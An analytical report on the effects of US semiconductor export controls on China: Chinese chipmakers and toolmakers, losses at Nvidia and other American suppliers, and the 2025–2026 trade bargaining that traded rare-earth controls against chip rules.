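If affected firms raise their research spending by 30% and the others by 20%, the estimated effect of the controls is 10 percentage points. The subtraction removes any trend that affects both groups equally. The estimate can still be wrong, because American officials often list companies that are already advancing quickly. Unlisted companies may also switch to Chinese suppliers in case they are listed next, which would make the effect look too small.

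### What Chinese firms did after losing American suppliers

One of the best comparisons comes from 2007, when the United States restricted exports to China of civilian goods with possible military uses. Officials first targeted 77 categories, then dropped 18. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, by Liu, Liu and colleagues, uses the dropped goods as the comparison. Chinese firms that had relied on the restricted goods imported far less of them, and increased their research spending by 49.1%, their patenting by 41.3% and their number of active inventors by 30.4%.

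These effects are large, but the goods were older and mostly simpler than today's chipmaking machines. A patent also doesn't show that a company can make a product reliably or in quantity.

Studies of the Entity List reach similar conclusions. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* covers companies on China's stock exchanges from 2017 to 2022 and finds that those on the Entity List applied for more patents and spent more on research. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* finds that the research intensity of affected manufacturers rose by 16.58% in the following year. Research intensity usually means research spending as a share of revenue, so it can rise simply because revenue falls. Part of the effect came through government subsidies, and the effect was stronger at state-owned companies. The controls may have prompted those subsidies, but Beijing might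 have paid them anyway.

Han, Jiang and Mei found in a 2024 study in *Management Science* that the targeted firms and their customers did worse, while the targeted firms' Chinese suppliers became more productive and produced more original inventions. More generally, separation from American technology led Chinese firms to patent more but earn less, because they were redoing other people's work. If the same pattern holds in chipmaking, the controls hurt Huawei and SMIC directly but help their Chinese toolmakers.

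Although some patent evidence shows a gain for China, *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) finds that Chinese patent filings overseas fell after the American restrictions, perhaps because Chinese companies expected to sell less in the United States. American filings in China fell by 12% to 40% in the affected fields.

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), the New York Fed study of American suppliers, also looked at how listed Chinese companies replaced the suppliers they had lost. These companies ended relationships with American suppliers and formed new ones with Chinese suppliers, so their total number of suppliers didn't change significantly. They also seem to have bought more from foreign companies that the controls didn't cover. But the data count relationships, so a Chinese supplier with a much worse product counts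 as a full replacement.

Together, these studies are fairly good evidence that export controls make Chinese firms try harder to replace American goods. They don't measure how many advanced chips those efforts have produced.

### SMIC without EUV

Without EUV machines, SMIC's most advanced process, N+3, achieves about the same transistor density as TSMC's N6, according to Shilov (2026) in *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A*. N+3 doesn't match modern processes in speed or energy efficiency.

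The dates of the main steps suggest that SMIC has kept advancing without catching up:

| Process | TSMC in volume production | SMIC in production | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 or 14 nanometres | 2015 | 2019 | 4 years |
| 7 nanometres | 2018 | 2021, in small quantities | 3 years |
| Density of TSMC's N6 | 2020 | 2025 | 5 years |

SMIC was making its first 7-nanometre chips before the October 2022 rule, so the rule can't have caused them. Earlier restrictions may have contributed, because Huawei needed a Chinese manufacturer from 2020 and brought SMIC demanding orders and engineering help. But with EUV machines, SMIC could have made the same chips in fewer steps and probably with fewer defects. The controls have pushed SMIC to get more out of its old machines while limiting the quality and number of chips it makes.

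In *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, Liang and Li (2026) consider SMIC's limited capacity to be a more immediate obstacle now to replacing Nvidia than chip design. If so, another Chinese design company adds little to China's computing power, because it mostly competes with Huawei for SMIC's factory space.

Ma (2026) reports in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* that SMIC's revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and its net profit more than doubled. Chinese customers supplied 90.8% of the revenue, up from about 60% in 2019. The article, published in the state-run Global Times, quotes industry observers who call the move to Chinese chips irreversible whether Washington tightens or relaxes its controls. The protected market gives SMIC money to invest, but much of the growth came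 from power-management, memory and controller chips, which don't need its most advanced process.

### Chinese tools, and the foreign ones China still buys

The controls initially made China buy more foreign tools. Equipment sales in China rose from $28 billion in 2022 to almost $50 billion in 2024, according to the industry association SEMI, partly because Chinese fabs were stocking up before the rules got stricter. These purchases gave China more capacity for older chips and delayed some sales that Chinese toolmakers might have won.

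Chinese fabs also became much more willing to try local machines. A former employee of Naura, a leading Chinese toolmaker, told Reuters that SMIC preferred American equipment and gave Chinese suppliers few chances until the American restrictions left it little choice. This is unusually direct evidence that the controls helped Chinese toolmakers. But Reuters also reported in December 2025 that Beijing was requiring chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from Chinese companies. That requirement applies even where foreign tools are still available, so it would help Chinese toolmakers even if Washington relaxed its rules.

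The memory maker YMTC shows both effects. BIS put it on the Entity List in December 2022. YMTC reportedly cut about a tenth of its staff the next month and delayed a new factory, but by early 2025 it was selling storage chips about as dense as the best foreign ones. It now aims for 70% of its chipmaking tools to be Chinese, although its most advanced chips still depend on foreign equipment, according to *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools* (Li, 2026).

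Lithography, which prints the circuit patterns, has been harder to replace. Chinese companies are strong in etching and deposition but can make only about five lithography machines a year, compared with ASML's 130, according to James (2026) in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. In July, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that a Shanghai company had delivered the first five immersion machines. Production should reach about 20 in 2027, with SMIC, the chipmaker Hua Hong and the memory company CXMT as customers, according to James (2026) in *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough*.

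These machines are for 28-nanometre chips and may be too imprecise for finer patterns, which require repeated passes that line up to within a few nanometres. Fabs also need machines that run nearly all day with few breakdowns, so they test new ones for months before relying on them.

The controls gave Huawei a reason to organise China's effort to build lithography machines. Huawei funds lithography suppliers and persuades fabs to test their machines, according to a Financial Times report described in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026). Before that, China had scattered suppliers but no company with enough money and influence to get a fab to commit to an unproven machine. Huawei probably would not have taken on this role if it could still order chips from TSMC.

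The leading Chinese machine still uses lenses from the German company Zeiss, which says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. How the lenses reached China is unclear. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, another toolmaker, claims that more than 90% of the key components in its chipmaking systems are Chinese, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). That figure may understate the company's dependence on foreign suppliers, because the remaining components may be the hardest to make.

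### The EUV prototypes

In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen. The machine produced EUV light but had not made working chips. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

A Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, has since unveiled a prototype of the light source alone and promised to sell it within three to five years. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that the prototype performs far below what commercial production needs, and that experts doubt China can build a viable EUV machine within a decade. Ahn Jin-ho, a South Korean EUV specialist, thinks China may publicise such prototypes partly to persuade Washington and its allies that their restrictions are pointless. Another South Korean professor said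 state-funded projects need visible results to attract more money.

The controls almost certainly sped up Chinese EUV research, since China would have less reason to copy ASML's machines if it could buy them. They have also kept EUV machines out of Chinese factories since 2019, so even if China has a working one in 2030, its chipmakers will have gone eleven years without one.

### DeepSeek on the Ascend 950

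On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek published the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that the system already handles substantial live traffic. *DeepSeek开源昇腾平台生产级推理代码DeepInfer 已承接V4.1 Flash流量* (Dale, 2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that the typical wait for the first piece of an answer on the Ascend 950DT is 277 milliseconds, even though requests average about 98,000 tokens.

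The chip does much better with a few users than with many. CFi.CN's *DeepSeek昇腾推理规模化落地 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026), an item from a Chinese investor news service, gives its speed as a share of an unnamed rival's:

| Task | Ascend 950DT compared with the rival |
|---|---|
| Answering one user when traffic is light | 94% |
| Reading requests at full load | 33% |
| Writing answers at full load | 42% |

At full load, DeepSeek earns 117.9 yuan an hour from each Ascend chip and 318.1 from the rival chip, according to CFi.CN's *国模国芯加速协同 昇腾950DT承接DeepSeek大模型推理* (2026). DeepSeek therefore needs about 2.7 Ascends to earn as much as it would from one rival chip, although the article presents the lower figure as a cost advantage. The Ascend is the better buy only if owning and running it costs less than about 37% of what the rival costs.

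DeepSeek is interested in Huawei's chips largely because compute is scarce. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) say that DeepSeek can't buy the compute it needs and that Huawei lacks a leading AI developer to prove its chips. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2028 or even 2027. They add that only a fraction of Huawei's dies and memory stacks meet the specification for the intended chip, so Huawei sells weaker versions of it.

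This is probably the clearest case of the controls speeding up the switch to Chinese chips, because DeepSeek's engineers are now fixing problems they could once avoid by using Nvidia's. But Beijing's limits on Nvidia purchases also push them to make that switch. The published code is for running a model, so it doesn't show that Huawei's chips can train DeepSeek's next one.

Nvidia may also lose useful advice from DeepSeek's engineers. Dale retells an account by Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese company 01.AI, that Jensen Huang visited DeepSeek to ask its engineers technical questions and they suggested improvements to Nvidia's chip designs. They are now giving more of that help to Huawei.

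### What American suppliers lost

Crosignani and colleagues compared American suppliers whose Chinese customers were added to BIS lists with suppliers of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China, but not to a listed company.

The share prices of affected suppliers fell by an average of 2.5% within 20 trading days, beyond what market movements would predict. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, which adds up to the study's total of about $130 billion across the 156 suppliers in the sample.

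Compared with similar firms, the affected suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6% and their employment by 6.6%. Their operating profit fell by a quarter of its average. They also ended 50–75% more relationships with Chinese customers that weren't on any list, perhaps because they feared those customers would resell to listed ones. Over the next three years, they didn't find enough customers elsewhere to replace the ones they had lost.

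Capital spending didn't fall significantly, which suggests that the companies cut jobs before they cut long-term investment. But capital spending goes mostly to buildings and equipment, so this result doesn't show what happened to research.

The study is good evidence that adding Chinese companies to export-control lists costs their American suppliers money. It is less useful for estimating what the AI chip controls cost, because it covers many industries and its share-price and accounting data end in 2022, just as those controls began. The $130 billion is a fall in share values, which reflects investors' guesses about many years of profits, so it isn't comparable with a year's lost sales.

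American toolmakers depend more on China than Nvidia does. China's share of Applied Materials' revenue rose from 27% in its 2023 fiscal year to 37% in 2024, as Chinese fabs stocked up. Lam Research got 42% of its revenue from China in the year to June 2024. Both companies specialise in etching and deposition, where Chinese competitors are strongest, so they could lose customers permanently even if Washington later relaxed the controls.

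### Nvidia's losses and its record sales

Nvidia's revenue from China grew for years after the first chip controls, but its revenue elsewhere grew much faster:

| Fiscal year ending in January | Revenue from China, including Hong Kong | Share of Nvidia's total |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $7.1 billion | 26% |
| 2023 | $5.8 billion | 21% |
| 2024 | $10.3 billion | 17% |
| 2025 | $17.1 billion | 13% |

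The sudden restriction on Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025 hurt more. Nvidia had made the chip for China and could find few other buyers, so it took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it couldn't use. It also lost $10.5 billion in revenue. A rule that gave Nvidia time to sell its stock would have cost it less.

In May 2025 Huang said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years, and in October he put its share of the advanced market at zero. These are his own figures, and they leave out the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies smuggled or rented.

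Legal sales briefly resumed in 2026. In August, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (Stan, 2026) reported that Nvidia still expected no data-centre revenue from the country. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reported that the company then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At $25,000 each, that would be 96,000 H200s, far fewer than the 600,000 that Reuters reported were in Hong Kong in early November. Nvidia may have shipped most of the 600,000 after the quarter ended or not yet counted the revenue, but Reuters' figure could also be too high.

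Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200 chips to China and left those sales out of its forecast, according to Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026). It still expects revenue of about $130 billion this quarter, up from a record $115.8 billion last quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). The H200 sales to China were about 2% of last quarter's revenue.

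### Would more sales pay for more research?

Lost sales can reduce research if a company is short of money, but Nvidia isn't. It spent $12.9 billion on research in fiscal 2025, up from $7.3 billion two years earlier. In the quarter to October 2026, it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders through buybacks and dividends.

At Nvidia's usual profit margin of about 75%, the $2.4 billion in Chinese sales would have earned it about $1.2 billion after the US government took its 25% of the revenue. That is 4% of what Nvidia returned to shareholders in the same quarter. Losing Chinese buyers costs Nvidia even less while memory and packaging are scarce, because it can use some of the parts in other chips.

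The Chinese market could have been much larger. In 2025 Huang valued it at about $50 billion a year, which is about 11% of Nvidia's annual revenue at its latest quarterly rate. But Nvidia couldn't have supplied all that demand without delaying other customers. If the AI boom ended and Nvidia had chips to spare, the argument about research money would be stronger.

The wider evidence is limited. A 2024 CSIS study by Andreas Schumacher found no negative effect on innovation across thirty firms, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). Companies plan their research years ahead, so toolmakers could still cut theirs later if the loss of Chinese customers lasts.

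### Fewer chips now or more Chinese chips later

Together, the controls have almost certainly reduced Huawei's output so far, because without them Huawei could still order dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea. The argument for allowing sales to China is more plausible if it covers only finished AI chips and leaves the restrictions on tools and memory in place.

Suppose that the chip ban is responsible for a third of Huawei's expected output in 2026. That would be about 290,000 H100e. Suppose also that this extra output grows by half each year, and that the ban keeps out the million H200s a year that Chris McGuire thought the January 2026 rule would allow:

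| | Kept out by the ban (H100e) | Extra Chinese output (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1,000,000 | 290,000 |
| 2027 | 1,000,000 | 440,000 |
| 2028 | 1,000,000 | 660,000 |
| 2029 | 1,000,000 | 990,000 |
| 2030 | 1,000,000 | 1,490,000 |

The ban would start to give China more chips per year than it would have without the ban around 2030, and more in total since 2026 about a year later. The case for the ban is stronger if the most important AI advances come sooner. But if permitted sales would also grow by half each year, the ban would always keep out more chips than it added.

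The one-third assumption probably favors the case for sales, since Huawei can already sell every chip it makes and lacks the memory and factory capacity to make more. If Beijing's purchase limits allowed in only 200,000 H200s a year, an American ban would keep out far fewer chips, but it would also do little to help Huawei, because Beijing would already be protecting Huawei's market.

Researchers could learn more by repeating the 2007 comparison with chipmaking tools. In December 2024 BIS restricted 24 kinds of equipment. If Chinese suppliers' share of the restricted kinds rose from 10% to 30% while their share of similar unrestricted kinds rose from 15% to 25%, the controls would account for about 10 percentage points of the gain. Researchers would also need to check whether the Chinese machines made as many working chips as the foreign ones.

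Beijing could provide a test of the chip ban by letting in many more H200s. If Chinese companies then cancelled orders for Ascends or moved engineers away from Huawei's software, that would support the claim that American sales slow Huawei down. If Huawei kept selling everything it made and its software kept improving, the sales would mostly have added to China's computing power.

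## Whether the controls are a security measure or a bargaining counter

The US government has traded away some of its chip controls and kept others. Since 2025 it has bargained with China over the H20, chip-design software and the Affiliates Rule, which extended the Entity List to companies owned by firms already on it. It has so far kept Blackwell chips and the main restrictions on chipmaking tools out of its deals. The bargaining was a change of policy from August 2023, when Gina Raimondo, President Biden's commerce secretary, told Chinese officials in Beijing that she would not negotiate over national security.

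### How chips entered the trade talks

President Trump began raising tariffs on Chinese goods in February 2025. By mid-April the American tariff on most of them was 145%, and China's tariff on American goods was 125%. On 4 April China also began requiring licences to export seven rare earths, including two metals that manufacturers need for the strongest magnets in car motors and missiles. Five days later Washington told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20.

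The magnet shortage soon led Ford to close a Chicago car plant for a week in May. That month the two governments met in Geneva and cut their tariffs, the United States to 30% and China to 10%, but the United States then accused China of holding back rare-earth licences. In late May the United States told the makers of chip-design software to stop selling to China. After more talks in London, China promised to issue the licences, and by early July the United States had lifted the software restriction.

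In mid-July the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said, "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets," and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 control a "negotiating chip" that the United States had used in Geneva and London. These remarks are strong evidence that the administration saw the control as a bargaining counter. However, the two men may have been presenting a favour to Nvidia as a trade concession, since its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Trump a few days earlier.

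### The Affiliates Rule and China's copy of American law

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the Affiliates Rule at the end of September 2025. It covered any company at least 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms on the Entity List. Their stakes were added together, so the rule covered a company owned 30% by one listed firm and 20% by another. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) estimated that suspending the rule would save only 245 licence applications in a year. That figure probably understates the rule's effect, because many sellers would drop a doubtful customer instead of applying.

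On 9 October China announced export controls modelled closely on American ones. Besides the foreign direct product rule, the United States has a separate rule for foreign goods that contain enough controlled American parts. China copied both of these, and the Affiliates Rule, for rare earths:

| What triggers control | American rules | China's October 2025 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Content of a foreign-made good | Usually more than 25% controlled American content by value, for goods going to China | At least 0.1% Chinese rare earths by value, for magnets and certain other materials |
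| Technology used to make it | Specified American technology, software or equipment | Chinese technology for mining or refining rare earths or making magnets |
| Ownership of the buyer | At least 50% owned by listed firms | At least 50% owned by a listed firm |

Under the Chinese rules, a German company selling a $100 magnet to an American customer would have needed Beijing's permission if the magnet contained 10 cents' worth of Chinese rare earths. China also planned to review each sale of rare earths for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, which would have given it a say over supplies to TSMC and ASML. Chinese officials can't inspect a German factory at will, but they could refuse its next shipment, much as BIS can refuse shipments to foreign data-centre operators.

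Trump responded by threatening an extra 100% tariff and controls on "critical software". He and Xi Jinping then met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and agreed a truce. Trump lowered tariffs, and China agreed to act against fentanyl ingredients, resume buying soybeans and pause its new rare-earth controls, according to *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026). The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year from 10 November.

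### Two more months

Under the terms of BIS's suspension, the rule would have come back into force automatically on 10 November 2026. On 23 September, Bessent announced that the truce would run until 10 January 2027. He had met Vice Premier He Lifeng to see "if we could do a bigger deal" (*US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10*, 2026). Bessent said China was buying the 25 million tonnes of soybeans it had promised but not enough of other farm products.

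Six weeks later BIS extended the suspension to the same date. It almost certainly chose that date because of the trade talks. BIS had said in 2025 that it would use the year to keep evaluating American security interests in these affiliates, but *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (BIS, 2026) gives neither the results of that evaluation nor a reason for the extension.

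China announced its matching extension on 9 November, one day before its own suspension ran out, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). It also extended the suspension of measures against American companies, including Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) on companies to which it had banned dual-use exports in April 2025. This is how the main controls stood in early December:

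| Control | Status |
|---|---|
| US Affiliates Rule | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| China's October 2025 controls on rare earths, batteries and other materials | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| China's 2024 ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| China's April 2025 licences for seven rare earths | In force |
| China's ban on dual-use exports to the American military | In force |
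| US controls on AI chips and chipmaking tools | In force, but looser for the H200 |

The truce therefore covers only part of each side's controls. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) stresses that the April licence requirements, which cover the most important magnet metals, never stopped applying. China can tighten supplies by approving licences more slowly, without openly breaking the truce.

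Both governments have also added restrictions during the truce. *US-China rare earth clash 2.0* (Seth, 2026) reports that in June 2026 China put ten American companies on its export control list and restricted 46 from government procurement. In August it tightened controls on drone parts in response to measures by two US agencies, and warned that it would go further if Washington did, according to *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (Global Times, 2026).

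The November remote-access rule was a harder test. China threatened countermeasures, but a week later it extended the suspension of its ban on gallium and germanium exports. A researcher at a Chinese trade institute called the extension a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility" in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). Beijing may instead be saving its response for the January deadline.

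The summits of 2026 have produced more on trade than on chips. After the Beijing meeting in May, the two governments set up a Board of Trade, which first met by video on 13 November. The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026) reports that they also agreed to discuss tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods. The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November brought no tariff changes, according to China Briefing's *Shenzhen APEC 2026* (2026). A consultant told Ng that the leaders might prefer to start with farm trade because it is much easier to settle than chip controls. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

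### Charging for permission to sell

In August 2025 Trump said he had asked Nvidia for 20% of its H20 revenue from China and that Huang had talked him down to 15%. AMD accepted the same terms for a similar chip. Later that month Nvidia told investors that the government had not published any regulation requiring the payment.

The arrangement was legally doubtful. The US Constitution says that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The government may charge exporters for a service, but in 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exports because it depended on the value of the cargo, not on how much the exporter used the harbour. A charge of 15% of revenue has the same defect. The Export Control Reform Act also forbids the government to charge a fee for a licence application. In the government's defence, Nvidia had agreed to pay, and an H20 chip shipped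 directly from Taiwan to China was arguably never exported from an American state.

For the H200, the administration designed the charge as an import tariff. It relies on section 232 of a 1962 trade law, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. The charge works like this:

1. Nvidia brings the chips from Taiwan to the United States, where the importer pays a 25% duty on their customs value.
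2. An American laboratory tests the chips.
3. Nvidia exports them to China under its BIS licence. The importer can't reclaim the duty, as importers of many other goods can when they send them abroad again.

Chips for American data centres and several other domestic uses are exempt. This makes the duty look like an export tax, since the main buyers who have to pay it are in China. But the importer owes the duty when the chips arrive, and courts have usually given presidents wide freedom under section 232. The Supreme Court's February 2026 ruling against Trump's tariffs under an emergency-powers law did not cover section 232. Nvidia would have the clearest right to challenge the H200 duty, but it has little reason to sue the government that issues its licences.

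Nvidia's $2.4 billion of H200 sales in the quarter to October would have brought the government about $600 million, if the customs value was close to the sale price. That is more than two and a half times the annual budget of BIS. A government earning that much from a licence has a reason to keep granting it, whatever the security case. The payment doesn't make the chips less useful to the Chinese military, though at most it might reduce sales a little by raising the price.

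The administration has used tariffs on other chips as a threat. In August 2025 Trump said he would put a 100% tariff on imported chips but exempt companies that built factories in the United States. When he imposed the narrow H200 duty in January 2026, he said broader chip tariffs might follow. Washington had already put a 50% tariff on Chinese chips at the start of 2025. That December it announced another tariff on older types of Chinese chips, set at 0% until June 2027. It can raise that rate if relations worsen, or offer to leave it at zero.

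### Chokepoints on both sides

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described this kind of contest in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). They argued that one side can lose far more than the other when trade stops, whereas many economists and diplomats had expected trade to discourage conflict because both sides would lose. Global networks tend to develop hubs because each new user gains by joining the hub everybody else uses. Banks, for example, send payment messages through SWIFT, a network based in Belgium. A government with legal power over a hub can watch what passes through it or cut off an opponent, as happened to Iranian banks in 2012.

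Both countries now use their hubs to block exports and to gather information. BIS can block chips, and it learns from licence applications who wants them and why. China can block rare earths, and in 2025 foreign companies complained that its officials were demanding detailed information about their products and customers. But each time a government cuts someone off, others have more reason to find another supplier. Chinese companies have invested in chipmaking tools, and in July 2025 the Pentagon bought a stake in MP Materials, an American rare-earth company, and guaranteed it a minimum price.

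Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that China is 2.7 times as exposed to shocks in the chip supply as the United States. China's large electronics industry probably explains much of the difference. The study, by Daniel Carey, uses input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. If chips make up 20% of the cost of electronics, and electronics 10% of the cost of a car, then chips account for 2% of the car's cost through electronics alone. Adding up all such links shows how far a shortage could spread. The study applies this method to a Taiwan crisis and to a separation of the two economies.

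The estimate supports the view that the United States has more leverage in chips, but it doesn't measure the whole contest. A Taiwan crisis would also hurt the American AI industry badly, so Washington can't use it as a threat. Spending figures can also understate the importance of cheap goods that a factory can't do without. In 2024 the United States imported about $170 million of rare-earth compounds and metals, according to the US Geological Survey, an amount Nvidia now sells in a little over three hours. Yet a shortage of rare-earth magnets closed a car plant within weeks.

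*New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that China refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths and supplies more than 5% of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers use. The American Enterprise Institute's *No Gas, No Chips* (2026) says the American chip industry can't realistically become self-sufficient, but that second suppliers and mineral reserves could greatly reduce China's leverage. Reserves would help soonest, since new mines and refineries take years to build.

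China's leverage works faster than America's but may not last as long. A carmaker may have only a few weeks' supply of magnets, while a Chinese AI company can keep using the chips it has for years, so a short dispute favours China. Over a decade the United States is probably in the stronger position, because replacing ASML's machines may be harder for China than refining more rare earths will be for other countries. Washington therefore has a reason to buy time, and Beijing has a reason to demand concessions before its leverage weakens.

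China would also suffer from a wider break. Bloomberg Economics found that exports of hardware for American data centres have supported China's growth this year (Hsiao, 2026, *Why US midterm sweep could cost China's AI exports*).

### Does a deal spoil the security case?

Critics of bargaining say that a control can't be vital to security if the government will give it up for soybeans and magnets. China's promise to export magnets doesn't change whether the H20 chip would help the Chinese military, which in their view is the only good reason to restrict it. They also fear that China will answer every new American control with a mineral ban, since that has worked before.

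Bargaining also makes it harder to win allies' support. Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule as part of its own deal with China while the Dutch were still dealing with the Nexperia crisis. A Dutch minister could reasonably ask whether the United States would trade away its controls on chipmaking tools after ASML had given up its Chinese customers. Such deals could also weaken the American argument at the World Trade Organization that the controls are justified on security grounds.

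Defenders of bargaining can reply that governments often give up useful weapons to remove a greater threat. The United States and the Soviet Union did so in arms treaties, even though the missiles they gave up had military value. American factories need rare earths, including those that make fighter jets and missiles. If China can stop those supplies, suspending a rule about affiliates may leave the United States safer overall. American law also allows this, since Congress authorised export controls for foreign policy as well as national security.

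This defence is strongest for the Affiliates Rule. Washington had applied the rule for only six weeks, and in return for suspending it got a pause in much broader Chinese controls. But China introduced those controls after the rule, and probably partly because of it, so the United States may have made a concession to undo damage it had helped to cause.

The H200 sales are harder to defend as a bargain. Neither government named any Chinese concession in return for them, and China then held back most of the purchases. A concession is worth little in talks if the other side doesn't want it. Beijing seems to care more about high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials had asked Washington to ease its controls on HBM. The HBM controls are a stronger bargaining counter, but trading them away would do more to help Huawei make its own chips.

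Denying a rival something also conflicts with using it as leverage. Leverage requires a believable promise to lift the restriction if the other side gives way. A supporter of permanent denial can't make that promise, and China gains nothing by conceding anything for Blackwell chips if it thinks it will never get them. The United States can use one control for denial and another for leverage, but neither works well if officials keep changing which is which.

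The remote-access rule is the best recent evidence that security still matters. BIS published it three days before the Shenzhen meeting, even though it was bound to anger China. But the government was also under pressure from the Nvidia scandal, and it could still offer to soften the rule in a later deal. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note from 2 December, Rhodium Group contrasts a transactional approach to China with strict enforcement and thinks something in between is more likely.

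### After 10 January

Scott Kennedy of CSIS told Ganglani that the main question is what it will take to extend the truce again, and that the dispute has shifted from tariffs towards export controls. If BIS is treating the Affiliates Rule as a security measure, it should publish what it learned during the suspension and either restore the rule or replace it with a narrower one aimed at the riskiest affiliates. Dropping the rule for good in return for farm purchases would be strong evidence that it was a bargaining counter. Another short extension would show little except that neither side is ready to settle.

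The remote-access rule will give clearer evidence. Its deadlines for comments and for data-centre licences fall after the truce runs out. Researchers could compare licence decisions before and after any trade deal. A sudden rise in approvals for similar customers would suggest that the deal had changed the policy. Researchers could apply the same test to additions to the Entity List, since Commerce made none during the first year of the truce.

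Congress could remove some of these decisions from the negotiations. The defence bill's ban on Blackwell-class sales would prevent Trump from offering those chips to Xi for at least 18 months. If he tries to weaken that provision, or signs it and then asks Congress for an exception as part of a deal, he probably still sees the chips as something to trade.

It will take longer to find out whether China's minerals forced the United States to bargain. MP Materials plans to open a large magnet factory in 2028. If Washington stops making concessions on chips once American manufacturers can get enough magnets from outside China, the shortage was probably the reason for the concessions. If it keeps letting China buy better chips, the minerals were at most part of the reason.
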